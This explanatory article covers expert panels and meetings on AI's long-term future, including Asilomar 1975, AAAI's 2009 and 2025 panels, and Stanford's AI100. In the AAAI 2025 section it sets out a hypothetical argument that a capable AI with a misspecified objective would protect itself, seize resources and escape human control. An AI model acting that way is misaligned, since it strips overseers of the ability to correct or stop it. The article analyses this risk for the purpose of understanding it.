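# Expert panels and conferences on the long-term future of AI

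## What are expert panels and meetings on AI's future, and how do they reach a verdict?

An expert panel on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is a group that a sponsor chooses to study where the technology is heading and write down its conclusions. Since 2008, scientific societies, universities, non-profit institutes and governments have appointed such panels or held meetings with the same purpose. Much of the discussion concerns near-term issues such as jobs, privacy, medicine and legal liability. Many panels and meetings have also considered whether future AI systems could cause a catastrophe for a society or for all of humanity, a question that divides AI researchers.

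Because nobody can run experiments on machines that do not exist yet, panel members mostly offer judgement on the long-term questions. To decide how much weight that judgement deserves, readers have to look at who the members were and how they settled on their wording.

### Four kinds of body

The simplest arrangement is the one-off panel, which a sponsor appoints for a single study. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set one up in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, brought together leading AI researchers and chaired the group with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panelists worked in three subgroups (the pace and control of AI, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law), talked by email and phone for several months, and met in person at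 the end of February 2009.

A standing body continues between reports and appoints a new panel for each one. Horvitz proposed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) because the AAAI panel's questions had proved too large for a single study, and Stanford University accepted the plan in 2014. According to AI100, a Standing Committee with rotating members frames the questions and recruits a Study Panel every five years to answer them again. The third report, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, came out on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Repeating the questions lets readers compare answers across decades, but they have to work out whether a change in the answer comes from new evidence or from new members.

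An invited conference lasts only days, and its participants sometimes issue a joint text. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that technology entrepreneurs and academics started in 2014, held one at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. The meeting, a sequel to one in Puerto Rico in 2015, lasted two and a half days and produced a list of 23 voluntary principles (Blue and Hogan, 2024, *Getting democracy wrong*).

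Governments can also appoint a panel themselves. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) by resolution in 2025, and its members published a preliminary report in 2026. They plan to update it during the year and add short thematic briefs as developments arise.

Some influential texts, such as sign-on statements, don't need a panel or a meeting. A few people write the statement and ask others to sign it without changes.

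### Four choices that shape the verdict

The sponsor first decides whom to invite. This choice can create a selection effect, a difference in verdict that comes from the choice of people rather than from evidence or discussion. If a sponsor invites only researchers who already fear AI, readers learn little from a fearful report beyond who was invited, and the same is true of a reassuring report from a group of sceptics. The skew can be unintentional. AI100's organisers had expected to spend several years preparing their first study, but they compressed the schedule because public interest in AI was growing so fast. Barbara Grosz, who chaired the first Standing Committee, and Peter Stone, who chaired the first Study Panel, admit in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that this left the panel's 17 members less varied in geography and field than the two had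 wanted.

A panel then receives its charge, the written instruction that tells it what to study. For the 2016 report, AI100's Standing Committee considered a general survey of the field, a close study of one technology such as machine learning, and a study of one area of use such as healthcare. It chose life in North American cities in 2030. The study therefore left out military uses of AI, as Grosz and Stone acknowledge, and anything the panelists expected to take much longer than 15 years. Readers can easily mistake such omissions for a judgement that the missing subjects do not matter. The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so its members can describe a danger to governments but not tell them which law to pass.

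Then the group has to agree on a text, and there are several ways of doing it:

- Discussion. AI100's first panel held online brainstorming sessions, drafted its sections in a full day of writing at a conference in February 2016, revised them repeatedly, and met again in July to pick out the main messages. Members who work this way can arrive at careful wording, but outsiders cannot see who gave ground.
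- A vote. Participants accept or reject each proposition, sometimes under a supermajority rule, by which a text passes only if a share well above half (90%, say) supports it. The count shows how strong the agreement was, and a high threshold tends to remove whatever is contentious.
- The chair's discretion. Horvitz and Selman wrote AAAI's interim report of 2009 as chairs, before any final report. They describe what the panel thought "overall" and what "some panelists" recommended, without giving numbers.
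- Signature. At a meeting in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the first famous Asilomar conference, participants drafted short statements called "entreaties". Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that at least 30 people had to put their names to an entreaty before the organisers would publish it. A list of signatures gives the number of supporters but leaves out everyone who read the text and declined.

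Whoever pays for travel to a meeting affects who can attend, and whoever pays for the research under discussion may be able to enforce the recommendations. Government money supported both the travel and the research of the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, which is a large part of why their meeting led to rules that laboratories followed.

### The basic terms

Five terms recur in the debate about long-term risk.

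- Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to extinction. A fatal crash of a self-driving car is a serious harm but falls far below this threshold.
- Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them.
- An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. Horvitz and Selman describe the idea as computers that one day begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves.
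- Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Writers disagree about which people and which tasks should count, so two groups can give different arrival dates simply because they are forecasting different things.
- Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

In the common argument that connects these terms, researchers build human-level AI, it sets off an intelligence explosion, superintelligence results, people lose control of it and catastrophe follows. A sceptic can reject any step. Someone can also accept that AI poses a catastrophic risk without believing in an intelligence explosion, for instance because people might use quite ordinary systems to help build weapons.

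### The 1975 Asilomar conference

Organisers of AI meetings have repeatedly looked back to a conference on genetics. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genetic material from SV40, a monkey virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is widely used in laboratories and also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the genes into *E. coli*, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off on the experiment.

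Other laboratories moved ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put antibiotic resistance genes into *E. coli*, where they still worked. Worried scientists appealed to the US National Academy of Sciences, whose president asked Berg for advice. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes what happened next. Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and in July *Science* printed their open letter asking for a voluntary moratorium on the experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium.

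The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Without the press that makes 134, close to Blue and Hogan's count of 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists. Invitations went to people the session chairs chose, researchers doing or considering recombinant DNA work, and specialists in judging its hazards. The organisers did not seek official government representatives. The National Academy sponsored the meeting, while the National Cancer Institute (part of the National Institutes of Health, or NIH) and the National Science Foundation paid for it, including travel and living expenses for many participants.

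Working groups wrote papers before the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. At the end of the third day the organisers drafted a provisional statement, and at the final session the participants debated each section, proposed changes and voted on the amended propositions by show of hands. After the meeting, the organisers redrafted the statement to reflect the votes and some later written comments. They dropped one section because the participants had never discussed it. Berg and colleagues reported "nearly unanimous acceptance" of the recommendations, but in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) Berg remembered outspoken opposition from some of the more notable participants. Both accounts can be true, since a show of hands does not record who was on the losing side or how strongly they felt.

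What they agreed was that most of the work should resume, under safeguards that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

| Level | Main precautions, each level adding to the one before |
| --- | --- |
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
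| Low | Access for laboratory staff only; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Gloves; negative air pressure; bacteria and DNA carriers that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria and carriers |

Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature required only minimal containment. Cloning DNA from primates required moderate containment and weakened bacteria. The participants wanted to postpone some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA with toxin genes. They acknowledged that their estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted strict standards at the start and adjustments as knowledge improved.

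The recommendations went to an NIH committee, and in July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for American laboratories. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment with three levels of biological containment. At the second biological level, laboratories had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law on the matter, and according to the National Library of Medicine, neither did any state or local legislature. The NIH still had influence because it funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold the money. Within a few years, researchers' experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since run hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

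The conference was narrower in scope than its reputation suggests. The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the participants did not discuss biological warfare or the ethics of altering human genes. Berg defended the omission, saying that those possibilities lay far in the future, while scientists were about to run the experiments the conference covered. He also doubted that the same format would work for disputes driven by money, religion or deeply held values, where a meeting of experts is unlikely to reach consensus.

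People who invoke Asilomar mean different things by it. Luis Campos, a historian of the conference, told the 2025 anniversary meeting that some remember it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of science, and some as a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape regulation. AAAI's panel met on the same grounds in 2009, partly for the symbolism, and its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, hoped to write a report as crisp as the biologists'. But they pointed out that the biologists had met during a moratorium, to deal with a fast-moving technique, while AI had so far advanced gradually. The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in 2017. Critics of the format, including Blue and Hogan, object that it leaves the public out.

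### The main bodies and meetings by date

| Year | Convener | People | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | Paul Berg's committee, for the US National Academy of Sciences | 155 participants, including 21 from the press | Report with containment rules |
| 2008–09 | AAAI | Panel of AI researchers under two chairs | Interim report by the chairs |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, in Puerto Rico | Invited participants | Open letter and research agenda |
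| 2016, 2021, 2026 | AI100's Standing Committee, at Stanford | A new panel each time; 17 members in 2016 | Public report |
| 2017 | Future of Life Institute, at Asilomar | Invited researchers, entrepreneurs and scholars | 23 principles |
| 2023 | Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | Researchers and company leaders, as signatories | One-sentence statement |
| From 2023 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Chinese and Western scientists | Joint statements |
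| 2024–26 | UK government, with other governments (International AI Safety Report) | Experts under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher | Interim report, then full reports |
| 2025 | AAAI | Second presidential panel on AI's future | Report |
| 2026 | United Nations General Assembly | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Preliminary report |

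## What did the AI researchers' own society conclude in 2009 and in 2025?

Two presidents of AAAI have each asked a panel of 25 people to assess where the field is going. The 2008–09 panel thought an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control were unlikely. The 2024–25 panel gave no joint judgment on either, but the two members who chaired its safety chapter treated loss of control as a serious problem. Most of the researchers who answered the panel's survey question about scaling up current methods doubted that doing so would produce human-level AI.

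### The panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz commissioned the first study as AAAI's president. Horvitz and Selman's panel had to consider the nature and timing of future successes in AI, including the prospect that computers would match or surpass human intelligence. It also had to respond to concerns about loss of human control and consider whether researchers needed guidelines.

The charge cited two writers. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed the intelligence explosion, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, had written about the "singularity", the moment when machine intelligence outgrows ours and the future becomes impossible to predict.

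The panel did not include Vinge or any of the other futurists whose views it assessed. Its 25 members, counting the two chairs, were mostly well-known AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz. Horvitz and Selman called them "thoughtful computer scientists". Stanford's AI100 report of 2016 described the group more broadly, as AI experts along with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. At least one member, Margaret Boden, was a philosopher and cognitive scientist.

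David McAllester, head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control, and David Waltz chaired the one on ethical and legal questions. Milind Tambe chaired the third, titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but in the report by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, its subject became "Shorter-Term Challenges". Despite the original title, Horvitz and Selman never estimated when human-level abilities might arrive. The group photograph from the Asilomar meeting of 21–22 February 2009 shows 19 of the 25.

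The public heard about the study before the chairs published anything. On 15 July 2009 Horvitz and Selman moderated an hour-long session on it at IJCAI, an AI conference in Pasadena, listed as *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Later that month the New York Times ran a front-page story, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). Its reporter wrote that the researchers were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control, but also that they "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences". In the article, Horvitz described a cultural change over the previous five to eight years, saying "Technologists are replacing religion".

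### What the interim report contains

The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published their interim report in August. They began by sorting popular expectations into two extremes. Some people, such as the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who wrote of a coming singularity, expected utopia, while others had learned from novels and films to fear robots out of control. Members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and on rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems, and came away with "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control.

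Three recommendations followed, with different degrees of support:

- Members shared a sense that research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, to keep unexpected outcomes to a minimum.
- Some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of it. They thought this would help people judge how likely each kind was and what risks it carried.
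- The group suggested telling the public and outside organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Scientists would explain why they felt comfortable, and would steer attention towards practical problems nearer at hand.

Those near-term problems take up more of the report than the long-term ones. Members wanted AI that protects privacy, explains its reasoning and uncertainties, and hands control back to a person smoothly. The legal and ethical subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, such as choosing the wrong medical treatment or weapon target. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people without having feelings.

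### What the panel left unargued

Horvitz and Selman wrote only a few pages and offered no direct argument for the low likelihood, though two passages come close. In the first, they trace radical expectations to futurists, novelists and film-makers. That may explain why the public worries, but Good was a statistician with an argument, and an idea's popularity among novelists has no bearing on whether it is true. In the second, they mention that AI scientists themselves describe progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace". This is better evidence, since researchers' hopes had outrun their results for decades, but it mainly counts against an early arrival. Good's claim was about what happens once machines design machines better than people do, and slow progress by human designers is weak evidence about that.

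A sceptic could have objected to Good's argument on several grounds. Machines might never match human designers. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, until progress stops. Or the time needed to build and test new hardware might limit the speed of improvement, however clever the designer. Horvitz and Selman don't say which of these objections, if any, persuaded the members. They also give no probability or time frame for "low likelihood", so readers can't tell whether the panel meant "not in the next 20 years" or "probably never". And they give no separate reason for doubting a loss of control, although people could lose control of a system that never improved itself.

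The recommendations are also in some tension. Some members wanted technical work on an intelligence explosion to help show how likely it was, while the group advised scientists to tell the public that it was unlikely. A person can hold both views, since we often judge a vague idea improbable before anyone has made it precise. But the tension suggests that the group's reassurance rested more on professional intuition than on analysis.

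The panel was more precautionary about deliberate misuse. Horvitz and Selman knew of no criminals or hostile governments who had used AI for malicious ends, but found it easy to imagine malware that learns about its victims over a long period and then acts in secret. Members thought it wise to invest in defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The chairs could reasonably have argued for treating the two dangers differently because malware already existed in 2009 and self-improving machines did not, but they didn't make that argument.

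The word "overall" in their text also hid a sharp disagreement. Lance Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, a post on his computer science blog, described a chat with McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on pace and control. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought the singularity could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer improves itself over and over, would come later. Fortnow disagreed, because he believed that people think in ways computers never can. This second-hand account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the person who led the discussion of the intelligence explosion expected one, which nobody could guess from the interim report. The speakers at the July briefing included the chairs of the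 other two subgroups but not McAllester.

Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that members found them too alarmist, which helps explain why the panel was so comfortable. The interim report likewise attributes the radical views only to laypeople, futurists or novelists.

In 2010 a reader on an internet forum quoted the panel's reassurance to the public and complained of finding nothing from the panel that justified it. A full report might have answered the complaint, and the chairs had called their text interim because they expected one to follow, but it almost certainly never appeared. *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays, reprinted Horvitz and Selman's text in 2012, still with the line saying that the final report had not come out. AAAI's own page on the study offers the chairs' report, slides from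 the Pasadena briefing and a link to the New York Times story.

The 2012 reprint came with two short commentaries. In one, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel thought the interim report reflected disappointment, because members had waited so long for a breakthrough that they could only picture AI as the narrow tools they already had. He expected ideas from neuroscience to change this, and gave the example of "deep machine learning", which uses many-layered networks loosely modelled on the brain's cortex and is the basis of today's chatbots. He wanted researchers to assume for the sake of argument that human-level machines were possible, and then ask how long people would have before they could no longer control them. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

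The other commentator, Vinge, listed only points of agreement, such as the value of better tools for collaboration. He wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would join the work over time, mostly for happy reasons.

### The panel of 2024–25

Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, organised the second study. Horvitz had asked about long-term futures and loss of control, whereas Rossi wanted to identify "the trajectory of AI research", so her panel covered 17 topics from hardware to geopolitics. Catastrophic risk takes up part of one chapter, and AGI has a chapter of its own. AAAI published the report in March 2025 with a note that the findings were the members' opinions and not their employers' (AAAI, 2025).

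Rossi chose 24 experienced researchers to join her. AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, said in an interview for Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that she and Rossi drew up possible topics and members together, and that the members then helped settle the main subjects and find more experts. Fifteen more people contributed to particular chapters, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe from AI, and Peter Norvig of Google, who both worked on the AGI chapter.

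Twenty-one of the 25 panelists listed a university affiliation, and seven had sat on the 2008–09 panel. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies behind many of the most capable systems, though two of the extra contributors came from Google. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online, with monthly calls for all members, separate calls for each chapter team and a full-day meeting in January 2025. One or more named chairs led each chapter, so readers can see who was responsible for a passage, which they could not do in 2009, but they can't assume that all 25 members agreed with it.

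### The chapter on ethics and safety

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the chapter closest to the 2009 panel's concerns. They trace the field's old reluctance to discuss the long term to several AI "winters", when interest and funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. The researchers who remained learned not to speculate, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took up the subject instead. If this explanation is right, the sceptics of 2009 may have been influenced by professional habit as much as by the arguments, though Conitzer and Russell don't discuss that panel.

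Unlike Horvitz and Selman, Conitzer and Russell set out the argument for loss of control in steps. First, it is hard to write down exactly what we want. They call this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and regretted it. A capable system with a badly specified objective will pursue that objective and not ours. Almost any objective is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and has more resources, so it will tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Once it is more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it. Conitzer and Russell trace the worry back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

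Conitzer and Russell then turn to alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Language models have made some of this practical, because developers can now influence a model's behaviour with plain English instructions, for example to pick the answer that sounds most like a wise and peaceful person. Conitzer and Russell think most researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. But they call today's methods "extremely brittle" and doubt that any of them is the right way to proceed. Their open problems include what early warning signs would show that a system was escaping human control, and whether anyone can formally prove a neural network safe.

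Much of the chapter is about ordinary harms, such as romance scams that use live face-swapping, unfair discrimination and autonomous weapons. Conitzer and Russell reject the idea that people who work on these harms and people who worry about extinction are rivals. They also take seriously the suspicion that companies advertise extreme dangers to make their products seem important, though they doubt companies gain much from saying their technology will end humanity.

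The chapter only partly answers the 2009 panel, because Conitzer and Russell lay out the reasoning but don't say how likely they think a catastrophe is, or by when. Russell had argued for years that AI could escape human control, so Rossi's choice of chair probably mattered. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the same report chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is instead mainly concerned with overclaiming, and with whether professional opinion and peer-reviewed papers can still dampen the hype on social media.

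### The survey of AAAI's community

Rossi wanted to include "the opinion of the entire AAAI community", so AAAI's staff sent out a questionnaire. It drew 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. The main affiliation was academia for 67% and corporate research for 19%, and 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. Rossi doesn't explain in her introduction how the staff reached people or how many received the questionnaire, so the response rate can't be calculated from it. The sample is small compared with the 10,000 people who attended AAAI's 2026 conference, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't.

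Respondents also picked which topics to answer. Just over 55% chose the questions on reasoning, but only 31% chose those on robots and other AI systems with bodies. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on AI with bodies, warned readers to keep this bias in mind. The percentages in the safety chapter (58.75%, 49.38%, 74.38%) fit a group of 160 exactly, about a third of the 475 respondents, and can't be shares of the full sample.

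Among the respondents to the safety questions:

- 75% picked misinformation as one of the most pressing ethical challenges, 58.75% privacy and 49.38% responsibility.
- 74.38% favoured education as a strategy for AI safety, 71.88% technical research and 60.62% regulation.
- 55.63% thought that researchers on short-term ethics and on long-term risk should coordinate better.

Loss of control is not among the top three challenges. Conitzer and Russell don't say whether the questionnaire offered it as an option, so its absence doesn't show that AAAI's community doesn't worry about it.

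In the result that made headlines, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Scaling means building larger models with more data and computing power, which has been the AI companies' main strategy. Respondents chose their own topics, so the 76% is probably a share of those who answered the AGI questions, not of all 475.

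Answers to the reasoning questions support the same conclusion. Some 61.8% of respondents estimated that symbolic AI, the older kind of program that follows explicit logical rules, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. But 79% of the people who chose this topic said it was relevant to their own research. Some of them presumably work on symbolic methods, and people tend to think their own specialism is necessary.

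Journalists changed the AGI question in their reports, and some also misreported who had answered it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* turned "current AI approaches" into large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and treated all 475 as having answered. The two terms differ, since a researcher could easily doubt that language models alone will be enough while expecting some other existing method to fill the gap. TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to existing models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the finding to "a panel of hundreds", which merges the 25 panelists with the people who filled in the questionnaire.

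Even in its original wording, the question covered only whether one route to AGI would work, not when AGI will arrive or whether it will be dangerous. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years through a new technique. "Current" also referred to methods in use in early 2025 at the latest, and the companies have kept changing them since.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an online post about the survey, reported that 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. This result is hard to interpret because the two options aren't really opposites. Companies that pursue AGI also claim to weigh the risks. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, a notable minority supported halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems,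 while the majority either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce it. Combining these two different objections makes opposition in principle look larger than it may be.

AAAI has treated the 2025 report as the start of a discussion. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes video conversations that panel members have recorded about individual chapters, beginning with the one on AGI in December 2025. For a companion project, a separate group of computer scientists held roundtables with AAAI Fellows, the society's senior honorary members, during and shortly after AAAI's 2025 conference. The group wrote in CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) that the ideas were its own and not those of the people it had consulted. Ellison said in May 2026 that the panel's report was still unfinished and that AAAI planned to add chapters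 in the coming months.

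## How does Stanford's One Hundred Year Study work, and what has it said about catastrophic risk?

Stanford intends to run its One Hundred Year Study (AI100) for at least a hundred years, and each new panel can start from the last one's report. That should make its findings easier to compare than those of AAAI's two panels, which met sixteen years apart and had different tasks. AI100's panels have published three reports. In 2016 the first panel saw no sign that AI was about to threaten humanity. In 2026 the third panel listed among its main findings that risks once regarded as science fiction were starting to emerge.

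### How the study works

In a memo that set out his aims for the study, Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that he wanted a university because it would be the most stable host for so long a project. He chose Stanford because it was strong in law, ethics, psychology and medicine as well as in computer science. The study has these parts:

- An endowment at the university, which the preface to AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) mentions. With money already in place, a committee shouldn't have to look for a sponsor before each report.
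- A Standing Committee. Besides recruiting the panels, it may write terms of reference for them, and it takes their findings to governments and other organisations.
- A faculty director at Stanford, who oversees the programme and its administration.
- A Study Panel for each report, which works for about a year and presents its findings in public.
- A public archive. Horvitz wanted it to hold the panels' deliberations as well as their reports, which would let a later panel find out which claims had been contentious.

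The Standing Committee can also call special studies between the five-year reports. At least three of its seven original members (Grosz, Horvitz and Tom Mitchell) had sat on AAAI's 2008–09 panel. According to AI100, Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, now chairs the committee. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) administers the study.

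The Standing Committee probably influences a report's conclusions more than the panel does, because it chooses the panelists and sets their charge. If it leaves a subject out of the charge, the panel can skip that subject without having to argue that it is unimportant.

### Loss of control in the framing memo

Horvitz listed 18 topics that panels might study, including privacy, warfare, the philosophy of mind, and loss of control. He wrote that people had worried about losing control of intelligent machines for over a hundred years. He described a scenario in which superintelligent systems stop acting in accordance with human wishes and threaten humanity, after either a slow, "insidious" development or a fast one. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, how people could make them less likely, and what research would help people understand an intelligence explosion.

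In 2014 Horvitz left open how likely radical outcomes were, whereas in 2009 he and Selman had reported that the AAAI group wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

But he was also interested in the worry itself. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. This is sensible, since frightened people can make bad policy whether or not their fears are correct. He asked whether premature anxiety about loss of control might slow or stop research that would help people, what lies behind the fear of superintelligence, and how popular media and stories feed it. So the memo treats loss of control partly as a technical problem and partly as a problem of public psychology. These need different research, and a panel could reassure the public without showing that the danger was small.

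Horvitz expected studies to reduce anxiety either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by advising people how to make them less likely. He didn't mention that a study might find the danger worse than people thought. This may only be a matter of emphasis, because he did ask whether the outcomes were possible, but the omission suggests he expected a reassuring answer.

He also weighed the risks against the benefits. Useful AI tools for healthcare and transport already existed, and people were dying because hospitals and others were slow to adopt them. He thought the harm from such delays would "likely continue to outweigh" the concerns some people had raised about AI. Horvitz gave no figures, though the comparison depends heavily on them. Analysts can try to estimate the deaths from slow adoption, but nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control. The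 harm from such a catastrophe would be so much larger that someone who put the chance at even one in a thousand might reach the opposite conclusion.

In the memo, Horvitz proposed that researchers specify what safe behaviour is for an autonomous system and then verify that the system keeps to it, using methods such as automated theorem proving. He also asked whether a system could recognise when it doesn't know enough to act and turn to a person for help. He noted that progress on these problems would also be relevant to loss of control. A hospital would want these properties in a machine that recommends treatments, even if its managers thought superintelligence was impossible.

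### The charge and the panel of 2016

The Standing Committee wrote its first charge in the summer of 2015. According to Grosz and Stone's summary, the committee asked the panel to identify possible advances over 15 years and their influence on daily life in cities, determine what scientific, engineering, legal and policy work these advances would require, and consider how to steer them to benefit society. The summary does not include loss of control.

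The Committee wanted to look at many uses of AI together, as they would combine in people's lives, so it picked cities, where most people live. It then narrowed the study to a typical North American city because the panel didn't have time to consider how much cities vary around the world. It left out military uses, but did not mean to play them down. Together, these choices took the panel a long way from catastrophic risk, because some of the routes to catastrophe that people worry about most, such as an automated war or a system that escapes control, aren't part of daily life in any one city.

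Thirteen of the 17 members worked at universities, including Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. The other four were Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research and Astro Teller of X, a sister company of Google. Fourteen worked in the United States, and one each in Canada, India and Israel. The Committee described the members as AI experts, along with scholars of law, political science, policy and economics. That list doesn't include philosophy, although AAAI's earlier panel had at least one philosopher.

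The members picked eight areas of city life where they expected AI to matter most:

- transportation
- home and service robots
- healthcare
- education
- low-resource communities
- public safety and security
- employment and the workplace
- entertainment

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the study's 2016 report, covers the previous 15 years and the next 15 in each of eight areas of life. The panel tried to name the main obstacle in each area, such as reliable hardware for cars and robots, and public trust for policing and poor communities.

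After the online sessions and the day of joint drafting, the text went through a long edit. The members thank Kerry Tremain for his help with the prose and Grosz for "mediating between two large, very passionate committees". The Standing Committee evidently had views on the draft as well as on the charge, but the published text doesn't show who wanted what. The members put a short executive summary and a five-page overview before the full chapters so that busy readers could stop early.

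### What the 2016 panel wrote about a threat to humankind

The main passage on extreme risk is in the executive summary. The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future.

The word "imminent" limits the claim. The panel was considering the period up to 2030, so a member could have signed this sentence while believing that AI would be extremely dangerous by 2060. Newspaper readers may well have taken it as general reassurance.

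A stronger objection is that the panel's reason assumes a machine must have lasting goals of its own before it can threaten people. In Conitzer and Russell's 2025 argument for AAAI, the danger comes from people giving the system a badly specified objective. Criminals or armies could also cause a disaster with systems that have no lasting goals. The panel could have correctly said that no system in 2016 was capable enough to make either scenario a near-term worry, which would have been a better reason.

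In the overview, the panel went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". This claim has no time limit, although the panel's charge covered only 15 years, and the panel didn't offer an argument for it there. The claim is also about robots from films, while the people who worry about superintelligence mostly have software in mind. It doesn't address whether superintelligent software is possible.

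The panel's most relevant evidence was that each AI system at the time did a particular task, and each new application took years of specialised research. If that had remained true, an intelligence explosion would have been hard to imagine, because a system that plays a game or reads an X-ray can't design its own successor. But this evidence described the methods of 2016 and gave little information about how long those methods would last.

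The panel was more worried about fear of AI. It predicted that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hold up work on making it safe. It also warned that poorly informed regulation could be "a tragic mistake", a possibility Horvitz had raised in his memo. This is a fair concern. The panel also recommended that governments hire people who understand AI and remove obstacles to research on security, privacy and fairness. It thought companies should let academics, government experts and journalists examine their systems, by reverse engineering if necessary. That access would help people looking for catastrophic risks as much as people looking for bias.

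Grosz and Stone write that the report helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office, and Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy in February 2017.

### What the chairs said in 2018

Grosz and Stone acknowledged that the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered "excessively optimistic or pessimistic", even though these were common in the press. The panel wanted a balanced and sober assessment by people closely involved in the technology.

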